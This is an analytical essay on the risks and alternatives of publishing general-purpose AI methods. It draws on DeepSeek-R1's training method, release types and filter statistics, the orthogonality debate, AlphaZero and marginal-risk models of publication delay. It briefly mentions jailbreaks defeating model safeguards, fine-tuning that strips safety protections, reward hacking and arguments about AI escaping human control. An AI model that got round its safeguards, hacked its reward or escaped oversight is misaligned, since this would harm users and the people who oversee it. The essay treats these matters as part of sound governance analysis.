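# Releasing general-purpose AI algorithms: the risk of proliferation and the alternatives to full publication

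## What can be released: methods, models, access and filters

A general-purpose AI algorithm is a method for learning, searching or planning that works across many tasks because the user supplies the goal. Whether developers should publish such methods is a recurring question in AI governance. AI researchers have traditionally published most of their findings, which lets others check the results and build on them. The worry is that publication also leads to proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors, beyond its originator's control. A method that works for almost any goal will also work for a harmful one. One proposed compromise is to keep the algorithm private and release only an ethical filter, a component that checks goals, requests, actions or outputs and blocks those it classifies as wrong.

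"Releasing AI" covers at least five acts, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another. A method is a procedure that someone can write down in a paper or as code. A model is what a developer gets by running a training method on data, usually with a great deal of computing power. In practice it is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the system performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, most cheaply by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small amount of new data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer has not published the training method or the data.

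| What the developer releases | What a recipient can do with it | What else the recipient needs | Can the developer undo the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea, in a paper | Rebuild the method, change it, apply it to new goals | Computing power, data, skilled engineers, often an existing model to start from | No |
| The code | Run the method without working out the details again | Computing power, data, some engineering skill | Not once others hold copies |
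| The weights | Run the model privately and fine-tune it | Hardware large enough for the model; a little data for fine-tuning | Not once others hold copies |
| Use through a service | Send requests and receive answers on the provider's terms | An account | Yes for future use, no for answers already given |
| The safety components | Screen requests and outputs, study the rules, rewrite them | A model to attach them to, sometimes a second model to do the judging | Not once others hold copies, though a provider can change its own version |

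### One model, five kinds of release

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how a method and a model can be released separately. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which some of the same researchers had first published in 2024.

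GRPO takes a question, has the current model write a group of answers (16 in this case), scores each one, and compares each score with the rest of the group. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and the group has $G$ answers, the "advantage" of that answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable. It limits how much each step can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. After 10,400 steps, an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had improved its score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school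 mathematics competition.

The subject, such as mathematics, enters the formula only through the scores, which express the objective (the score or instruction that specifies which outcomes a method should produce). R1-Zero's objective was simple. A program compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's code against test cases, and added a reward for using the required format.

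A reader of the paper therefore has the whole idea but needs much more to use it. The DeepSeek team used roughly 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, nearly all with answers that a program could check. They ran 512 specialised processors for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 more to train R1. Guo and colleagues put the total cost, including data preparation, at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That total excludes the cost of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model they started from, which has 671 billion weights and had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Without a base model of that kind, the published idea is of limited use. But DeepSeek had made its V3 model open-source in December 2024, so outsiders could obtain the most expensive component too.

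Code supplies the details that decide whether an idea works in practice. The DeepSeek team compared GRPO with an older training method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was left at the default value found in most open-source versions, but nearly as well once the team tuned that setting. Someone who has only a paper must find such settings by trial and error, and pay for the trials, whereas well-tuned code already includes them. For R1, the team published the main settings and described its training software module by module, which makes the software quicker to recreate.

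The weights of R1 are public under the MIT licence, which places very few conditions on use. Anyone with hardware that can hold the model can run it without the training data or any knowledge of GRPO. DeepSeek also released smaller models that need less hardware. It made them by fine-tuning other companies' open models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. DeepSeek cannot see what people ask a copy that runs on their own machines, or stop them from altering it. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its safety protections.

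DeepSeek also runs R1 as a service. Users get the same answers without running the model on their own hardware, but on the provider's terms. OpenAI (2025) describes the usual controls in an update on its voluntary safety commitments. Staff write usage policies, monitor how people use the models, and take enforcement action where they find abuse. A provider can also correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model.

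A developer that controls access to a model through a service still cannot easily recall the answers it has sent out, and others can train models on them. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output show how much ability can be transferred this way. DeepSeek also found many answers from OpenAI models on the web pages in its own base model's training data. It acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, though it did not include them deliberately.

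The remaining components are for safety, and R1 has two kinds. One is a built-in safeguard, a restriction the developer trained into the model itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) divides R1's training into four stages, and only the last uses rewards for safety. To produce these rewards, the DeepSeek team trained a scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe".

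The other is a separable filter, which the problem-solver can run without. DeepSeek calls it a risk control system. It first checks each user query against a list of keywords. When a query matches, the system sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven written safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service retracts the answer. The paper prints these instructions in full, so anyone can adopt or rewrite them, but using them requires a capable general model to do the judging.

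Guo and colleagues measured the filter's effect by putting 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English to R1 and having GPT-4o classify the responses. The filter reduced the share of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5%. When they wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, it reduced the share from 85.9% to 4.3%. Part of the reduction came from refusals, which rose from 5.6% to 27.3% on the plain questions and from 1.9% to 87.3% on the jailbreaks. With the filter, R1 was fairly safe by the standards of its day, but most of its resistance to deliberate misuse came from the filter, which is not released with the weights. The team recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar filter, but anyone who does not want one can leave it out.

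### Why a method is harder to control than a model

DeepSeek could have kept R1's weights on its own servers, monitored requests and tightened its filter as new jailbreaks appeared. It could not have published the training method GRPO under similar controls, because explaining a method well enough for others to check it also tells them how to use it. By October 2025, other groups had studied and modified GRPO. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists variants including one that drops the division by the standard deviation and another, DAPO, that loosens the limit on each training step. All of this work would remain even if DeepSeek withdrew its paper.

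Published weights are as hard to recall as a published method, but a downloaded model keeps roughly the abilities it had on the day of release unless someone works to improve it. The consequences of publishing a training method are harder to foresee, because the method carries over to later base models that do not exist when its inventors decide to publish. However, a method takes far more resources to use than a finished model, so a person with harmful aims and few resources will get much more out of the model than out of a paper describing the method.

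### From open publication to selective disclosure

For most of the 2010s, AI companies routinely published their ideas. In February 2024, Semafor described the field as an outlier in a secretive industry, because big technology companies had lured academics with high pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. The best-known design from that period is the transformer, which Google researchers published in June 2017 and which underlies today's language models. OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT.

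OpenAI began with an unusually strong version of the same commitment. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015), then a non-profit, promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes that sentence with a different ending, "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is no longer on OpenAI's page, but the founders seem to have attached a condition to openness from the start.

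OpenAI made the condition explicit in its 2018 charter, writing that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. A year later, worried about releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2, it held them back for some months. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced in retrospect. None of the five principles he sets out there concerns publishing research. OpenAI still promises wide distribution, but of access to its services.

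The charter gave safety as the reason for publishing less, but people in the industry give mostly commercial reasons for what followed. Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, dates the change to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed how much money there was in selling models. Before then, according to Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI company You.com, "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". Companies now decide separately whether to disclose each part of a system. Cohere, a Canadian developer, released the model and training data of its multilingual project Aya. For its commercial models, it withholds proprietary data and some performance improvements, citing both business and safety reasons. The software firm ServiceNow published the weights of a coding model, but when it writes about technology close to its products, it replaces its own data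 with public data.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had tightened its internal review of papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, meant to keep competitors from benefiting, and more obstacles for work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Such an embargo only delays the spread of a method. That may be enough for a company that wants a head start, but it does little about misuse in the long run. Obstacles to publishing a product's weaknesses are harder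 to defend on safety grounds, since users and outside researchers need to know about those weaknesses.

In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a study of all 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation of more than $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. Herald Business reports that 166 of them (52.4%) had never led a research paper. The top 16 companies accounted for 92% of all citations, and OpenAI alone accounted for 39.4%. Xu (2026) explains in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that a company "led" a paper if one of its researchers was first or corresponding author, and that the study counted preprints as well as journal and conference papers.

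The study's main limit is that it did not track blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce their models, sometimes with code, data or weights attached. In Xu's article, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, argues that the venue matters less than whether a company discloses enough for others to verify its results and build on them. The sample also includes only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta. The headline figure pools almost three decades, so it cannot show whether companies have become more secretive.

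The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring change. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities use it to score large AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and risks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall comes from changes to the index, because the researchers revised their criteria for 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Leaving out two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, would raise the 2025 average only to about 45. The effect of the new criteria is harder to remove. But some of the decline is clearly real. Meta, whose score dropped from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4.

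In the index, developers of open-weight models disclose more on average than other developers, but releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about everything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, are quite opaque. IBM scored highest, at 95, and was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it.

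## Why a general method can serve any goal

The safety case for withholding a general-purpose method doesn't depend on why companies now publish less. It rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A general-purpose method takes its objective as an input, so whoever runs it chooses the goal.
2. Publication gives the method to anyone.
3. Some of those people have harmful objectives.
4. Lack of ability was part of what held them back.
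5. So publication widens the range of harmful goals that people can achieve.

The premises do not establish the conclusion, because premises 2, 3 and 4 could each be true of different people. Those with the hardware to use the method might be harmless, and those with harmful aims might lack money more than ability. The conclusion follows only if some people have a harmful aim, can run the method, and lack little else that the aim requires. How many such people there are is an empirical question, and I suspect most of the serious disagreement is about that. Premise 1, which is more technical, is broadly true, although "any goal" overstates it.

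### The objective as an input

For example, a very simple farm planner could have a table that predicts the crop yield and pollution from each of three actions, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Crop yield | Pollution | Yield minus pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 9 | −7 |

The planner gives each action $a$ a score $S(a)$ and returns the action with the highest score:

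$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} S(a)$$

If the user scores yield alone, the planner picks the second action. If the user scores yield minus pollution, it picks the first, and if the user scores pollution alone, it picks the third. Only the definition of $S$ differs between the three cases. The predictions and the code that compares the scores stay the same.

The pollution column is as useful for avoiding pollution as for causing it. Deleting it would stop a polluter, but a careful farmer could no longer tell the clean option from the dirty ones. An objective can also be harmful just because it leaves something out, as when a farmer who scores options by yield alone causes six units of pollution without wanting any.

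Much larger systems have the same structure. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the standard approach in AI: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". DeepSeek's training method GRPO fits this description because its formula works the same way whatever the scores reward.

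The best-known attempt to define this kind of generality is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they settled on their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) contrasts this emphasis on a variety of tasks with an earlier definition based on optimising reward.

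Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one. Explaining it in words would demand too much, since even a dog or a cat gets little from a direct explanation. They chose a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns it, which might be winning a game or solving a puzzle. Their formal measure of an agent $\pi$ is

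$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, which is a task together with its rules for giving reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment in $E$, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

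By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, has very little intelligence because it does only one complicated thing. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

The formula captures what people mean by a general method, but it doesn't show that such a method can achieve any particular goal. Complicated environments count for so little that an agent could score very highly and still fail at a specific complicated task, such as running a fraud. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the weights. No one can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. For the same reason, no one can build AIXI,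 the theoretical agent that would get the maximum score. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, cite AIXI as a model of maximal intelligence under every possible reward. This is a fair point about what is conceivable, but it is weak evidence about methods people can run.

General methods can work despite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't weight all environments equally. Similarly, practical methods only need to handle problems with some regular structure. Unfortunately, the problems people must solve to achieve harmful goals have plenty of structure.

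Supplying a goal has also become easier since 2007. Language models accept goals explained in plain language, an ability that Legg and Hutter thought too much to assume. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, writes that these models get their goals from users' prompts and have no autonomous drive.

### Would an intelligent system refuse a harmful goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is his orthogonality thesis, and it implies that even a highly intelligent system won't necessarily recognise a bad goal and drop it. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may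 not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom doesn't think it depends on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could override them. There may also be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a system might plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

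Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow, "instrumental" intelligence, but they object to its use in the argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. That argument also needs the premise that AI will escape human control, and they think this premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. People can reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, so a system with much greater general intelligence should be able to as well. They conclude that the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

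Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that reflecting on a goal requires some standard for judging it. An AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips would judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and would nearly always keep the old one. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI, whose own goal is to preserve ecosystems, threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts that goal, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. Changing its goal would then produce more paperclips than keeping it.

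*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples that also depend on the agent's environment. They count against a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in some environment. Häggström also concedes that moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist, leaves some questions about the argument unsettled.

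A more practical objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible and gives almost no information about what is likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from claims about one to claims about the other. Most developers want AI that is compatible with human interests, and if such AI is about as easy to build as any other kind, most advanced AI will be compatible. I think this objection is right and a good reason not to treat the thesis as a forecast. Bostrom's own paper notes that the thesis is about logical possibility.

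Heylighen goes further and argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with knowledge from the text they learn from. This is plausible for a finished model, because its knowledge and values are mixed in the same weights. Nobody can swap its goal as cleanly as in the farm planner. But a training method contains neither human text nor the values learned from it. Someone who has the method, a model and the means to train it can reward any behaviour they like, including behaviour that goes against the values the model picked up.

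Most of this debate matters less for publication than for predictions about superintelligence. Those predictions concern what an AI would want if people lost control of it, whereas in the argument about publication people choose the goals. Premise 1 requires only that a method's planning or learning ability also works for a harmful objective. Even Müller and Cannon, who reject the argument that superintelligence threatens human survival, accept this, warning that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. The forum post summarises Stuart Armstrong's argument that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that people can build general-purpose planners or repurpose an advanced AI's planning abilities. The farm planner is a toy example, but it shows that a planner can be repurposed.

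### AlphaZero: one method, three games

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the clearest historical case of a strong method that can be applied to different tasks. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied it to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a search simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't yet tried often. The program plays both sides and scores each finished game by the rules as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities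 closer to the moves the search favoured. The improved network plays the next games. The whole process starts from random play and uses no human games.

Only the scoring makes this procedure train a player to win. If someone swapped the +1 and the −1, the same code would train a player to lose.

The researchers used the same network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours of training. It overtook Elmo, the 2017 shogi champion, in under 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, in 8 hours. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games.

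| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs relied on features that experts had refined by hand over decades, and these features were no help in other games. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong.

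AlphaZero was less general than that may sound. The team trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that learned chess could not play shogi. They gave each copy the exact rules, which let it simulate the consequences of any move perfectly, and every game ended with a clear result. Practice games were also easy to generate with enough hardware. The team used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them and another 64 to train the networks, and each copy trained on about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. Müller and Cannon ask how a program that knows nothing beyond an 8×8 board could ever act outside it and endanger humanity, and AlphaZero itself could not.

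AlphaZero is good evidence that one method can serve many goals when each task has exact rules and a clear score and allows unlimited practice. Few harmful projects meet all three conditions. Someone planning a physical attack, for example, cannot rehearse it millions of times and may have no reliable way to simulate it.

### Are harmful goals hard to score?

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, Aguirre (2025) claims that an AI system can usually learn to achieve a goal if people can cleanly define the goal or a measure of success. Heylighen argues that people can never fully meet this condition in open, real-world settings, because the outcome of a decision depends on so many interacting variables that no computer could evaluate all the combinations. Any simple score therefore leaves out countless constraints. This leads to reward hacking,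 where a system raises its score without doing what its designer wanted. Heylighen gives the everyday example of a scientist who, when judged by the number of publications, splits one result into several thin papers.

This limits some harmful uses more than others. Some harmful goals have clear measures, such as the amount of money stolen or the number of accounts broken into. Others, like swinging an election, are hard to measure and offer few chances to practise.

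The objection is also weaker for malicious users who are indifferent to side effects, because they have fewer things to get right. Much of the difficulty in specifying a good goal comes from side effects that the user cares about but forgets to mention. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and suffered because he had left out wanting to eat and to hug his family. Someone who doesn't care about side effects can leave them out on purpose. A malicious user still needs the plan to work, so reward hacking will waste some of that user's effort too.

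Language models make it easier for everyone to specify a goal. Heylighen thinks they can focus on what is relevant because they have learned it from human writing, so users would no longer have to spell it all out. If so, the knowledge that makes a model less neutral about goals also makes it easier to give the model a goal.

### Access, motive and ability

Premise 2 is too strong because anyone can read a published method, but far fewer people can use it. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom expects that more groups could then use AI close to the state of the art, and that influence over AI would more closely match existing wealth and power. Governments can also control computing power to some extent. A published training method therefore helps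 companies, states and well-funded groups first, and helps individuals mostly when somebody releases a model made with it.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 3. Bostrom's examples of harmful uses include cyberattacks, new tools for terrorists and assassins, and systems that help oppressive regimes target dissidents. The number of users matters as well as their motives. If each of $n$ people who can use a method has a small, independent probability $p$ of using it destructively, the chance that at least one does is

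$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the probability is about 1% for 10 people and 63% for 1,000. Bostrom's paper on openness applies similar reasoning to developers of superintelligent AI, arguing that a large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one willing to proceed without adequate safeguards. Real people's decisions are not independent, since people copy one another and the same laws deter them. The formula also covers only whether someone is willing to try, not whether the attempt would succeed.

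Premise 4 addresses that question, and it seems to me the weakest of the four. Many harmful goals are limited by materials, money or access. Suppose a project requires know-how, materials and a way to reach the target, and someone has an independent 10% chance of getting each one. Their chance of getting all three is one in a thousand. A method that supplied all the know-how would raise it to one in a hundred. That tenfold increase is bad, but 99 out of 100 attempts would still fail, and a person with no way of getting the materials would gain nothing.

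These numbers are invented, and the obstacles are not really independent. A better planner might also find a cheaper substitute for the materials, or a way to raise the money. For some harms, know-how is most of what is missing. Breaking into computers, for example, takes little equipment. An oppressive government already has money, police and data about its citizens, and may lack only a good method for finding its critics in that data. Premise 4 fits such a government much better than it fits a lone attacker with a grievance and a laptop. So does premise 2, because governments can pay for the computing power. The argument is therefore strongest for capable organisations with bad aims, although discussions of misuse often start with the lone attacker. Even for those organisations, it does not show a particular paper's marginal risk, which is how much the paper adds to what they could do without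 it.

### Electricity, computers and AI

The argument works just as well for helpful objectives as for harmful ones. Some people with helpful objectives were held back partly by a lack of ability, and publication widens what they can achieve. The argument also works for earlier general-purpose technologies. Electricity powers hospitals and torture devices. A computer fits premise 1 almost perfectly, since it takes a program as input and runs it whatever the program is for. Few people think engineers should have kept the computer's design secret. The argument shows that publication has a downside, but not whether the downside outweighs the benefit.

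In his paper on openness, Bostrom treats worrying applications as something that comes with any general-purpose technology, and judges that faster AI progress would probably do more good than harm in the near and medium term. He suggests exceptions for releases that are specific to a harmful use, such as the code for autonomous weapons. But such exceptions rarely apply to basic research. Work on deep learning and reinforcement learning aims at general solutions, so there is usually no separate harmful part to hold back.

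I think the best argument that AI differs from electricity and ordinary computers is that it supplies some of the know-how itself. Electricity provides power and an ordinary computer provides speed, but a person still has to work out what to do with them. Aguirre contrasts ordinary software, which follows precise instructions, with AI systems, which learn to achieve a goal without anyone telling them how. Aguirre warns that advanced AI would spread the ability to create new destructive technologies and separate that ability from the social and legal systems that hold people responsible. This could happen, for example, if software replaced accomplices. An ambitious harmful project has usually required skilled helpers, any of whom might refuse or go to the police, and software that could do their work would remove that check.

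However, earlier tools also replaced skilled people. Statistical software does work that once required a trained statistician, and textbooks have always given expert knowledge to readers whose motives nobody checks. Societies mainly outlawed harmful uses and guarded dangerous materials, without restricting the general tools. Those measures still work against anyone who needs materials or has to act in the physical world.

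Methods like AlphaZero seem to differ from earlier tools only in degree. Their users still had to supply the rules, the score and a great deal of hardware, and they got a system that played one game. The case for a difference in kind becomes stronger as a system does more of the project, from choosing the steps to carrying them out. Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People get that combination from a trained system, so a published method contributes to it only when someone has the resources to turn the method into such a system or to improve one that is already available.

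## How published methods spread and what publication adds

Publishing a method helps a harmful project only if the project could not have got an equivalent elsewhere. Secrecy delays the project by a few months at most if another laboratory is about to publish the same idea, but it matters far more if nobody else would find the idea for a decade.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open-weight models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. The definition also applies to methods if the comparison includes what people would soon be able to do anyway, because a method that one laboratory keeps private may appear in another's paper a few months later.

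A lot depends on the comparison. An open model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens sounds alarming, but less so if a search engine finds the same information. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can get round a service's safeguards too. Their framework has six steps, to go through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, how, and with what resources.
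2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond, including by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models add to it.

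Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people, but low for finding security flaws in software. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and people with no particular skill can then run it on a laptop or phone. In the case of security flaws, attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same ones, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model.

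The judgement about software flaws did not last. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Kapoor and colleagues may well have been right in 2024, and they had listed the assumption most at risk, that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise warns that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow.

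Judging releases one at a time can also hide their combined risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every release in a long series can look harmless. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, though no single developer added much. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also does not weigh risks against benefits, covers only threats that people have already thought of, and cannot make developers and platforms coordinate.

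### A simple model of delay

Suppose a laboratory discovers a method that others would discover and publish $L$ months later. Harmful uses of the method cost society $h$ a month, and helpful uses are worth $b$ a month. After $L$ months everyone has the method either way, so publishing now changes only the months in between:

$$\text{added harm} \approx L \times h \qquad\qquad \text{added benefit} \approx L \times b$$

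If $L$ is 5 months, $h$ is $2 million a month and $b$ is $3 million a month, publishing now adds $10 million of harm and $15 million of benefit. If $L$ is 20 months, it adds $40 million of harm and $60 million of benefit. Because $L$ multiplies both, a longer delay increases the harm and the benefit without changing which is larger. So expecting someone else to find the method soon is a reason to think the decision matters little, but not a reason to publish.

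A recent case gives some idea of how long $L$ can be, although it involved a model rather than a method. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution paid off. GLM-5.3 may also be slightly weaker, as it scores 160 on the cybersecurity index of the research group Epoch AI, against 165 for Mythos Preview. A full match would then have taken somewhat longer.

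In this case, the delay prevented some of the harm because defenders could use the time to prepare. If they need $D$ months of private access to fix the worst flaws, immediate release leaves them exposed for all $D$ months, while a delay of $L$ months leaves them exposed only for whatever remains of $D$. With monthly harm $h$, the delay therefore avoids $h$ times the smaller of $L$ and $D$. A 5-month delay avoids 3 months of harm if defenders need 3 months, and 5 months of harm if they need 12. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the delay only postpones the harm.

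The model fails when harm is irreversible, because it relies on the world being the same after $L$ months whichever choice the laboratory makes. Deaths caused by early publication are permanent. Suppose that in each month the method is public there is a 0.2% chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster costing $500 billion. Publishing five months early then adds about a 1% chance of disaster, or an expected loss of $5 billion, a thousand times the $5 million net gain in the first example. Publishing early would break even only if the monthly chance were a thousand times smaller, and nobody can measure probabilities that small. Waiting also leaves the laboratory free to change its mind, because it cannot undo publication.

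A developer who considers only the most likely time to rediscovery can underestimate the risk of publishing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others will find the method in 5 months and a 20% chance that nobody will for ten years. The most likely delay is 5 months, but the formula uses the average, which is 28 months. That raises the estimated chance that early publication leads to the disaster from about 1% to about 5%. Most of this risk comes from the unlikely case where nobody else would have found the method for ten years.

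It also matters who rediscovers the method. If a second laboratory finds it and keeps it secret, criminals still do not have it, so $L$ should be measured up to the point when the method reaches people who would misuse it. Developers also partly determine $L$ themselves. If ten laboratories each publish because one of the others soon would, each can truthfully say that its own publication adds little risk, although together they could have kept the method private for much longer. Competition makes such restraint hard to sustain.

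### What slows a published method

How much a paper adds depends on what else people lack. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal (2020) worries about a future in which very many people can build dangerous AI, and thinks this is more likely if software, rather than computing power, limits AI progress. If people have enough computing power and lack only the idea, publishing the idea gives them the ability almost at once.

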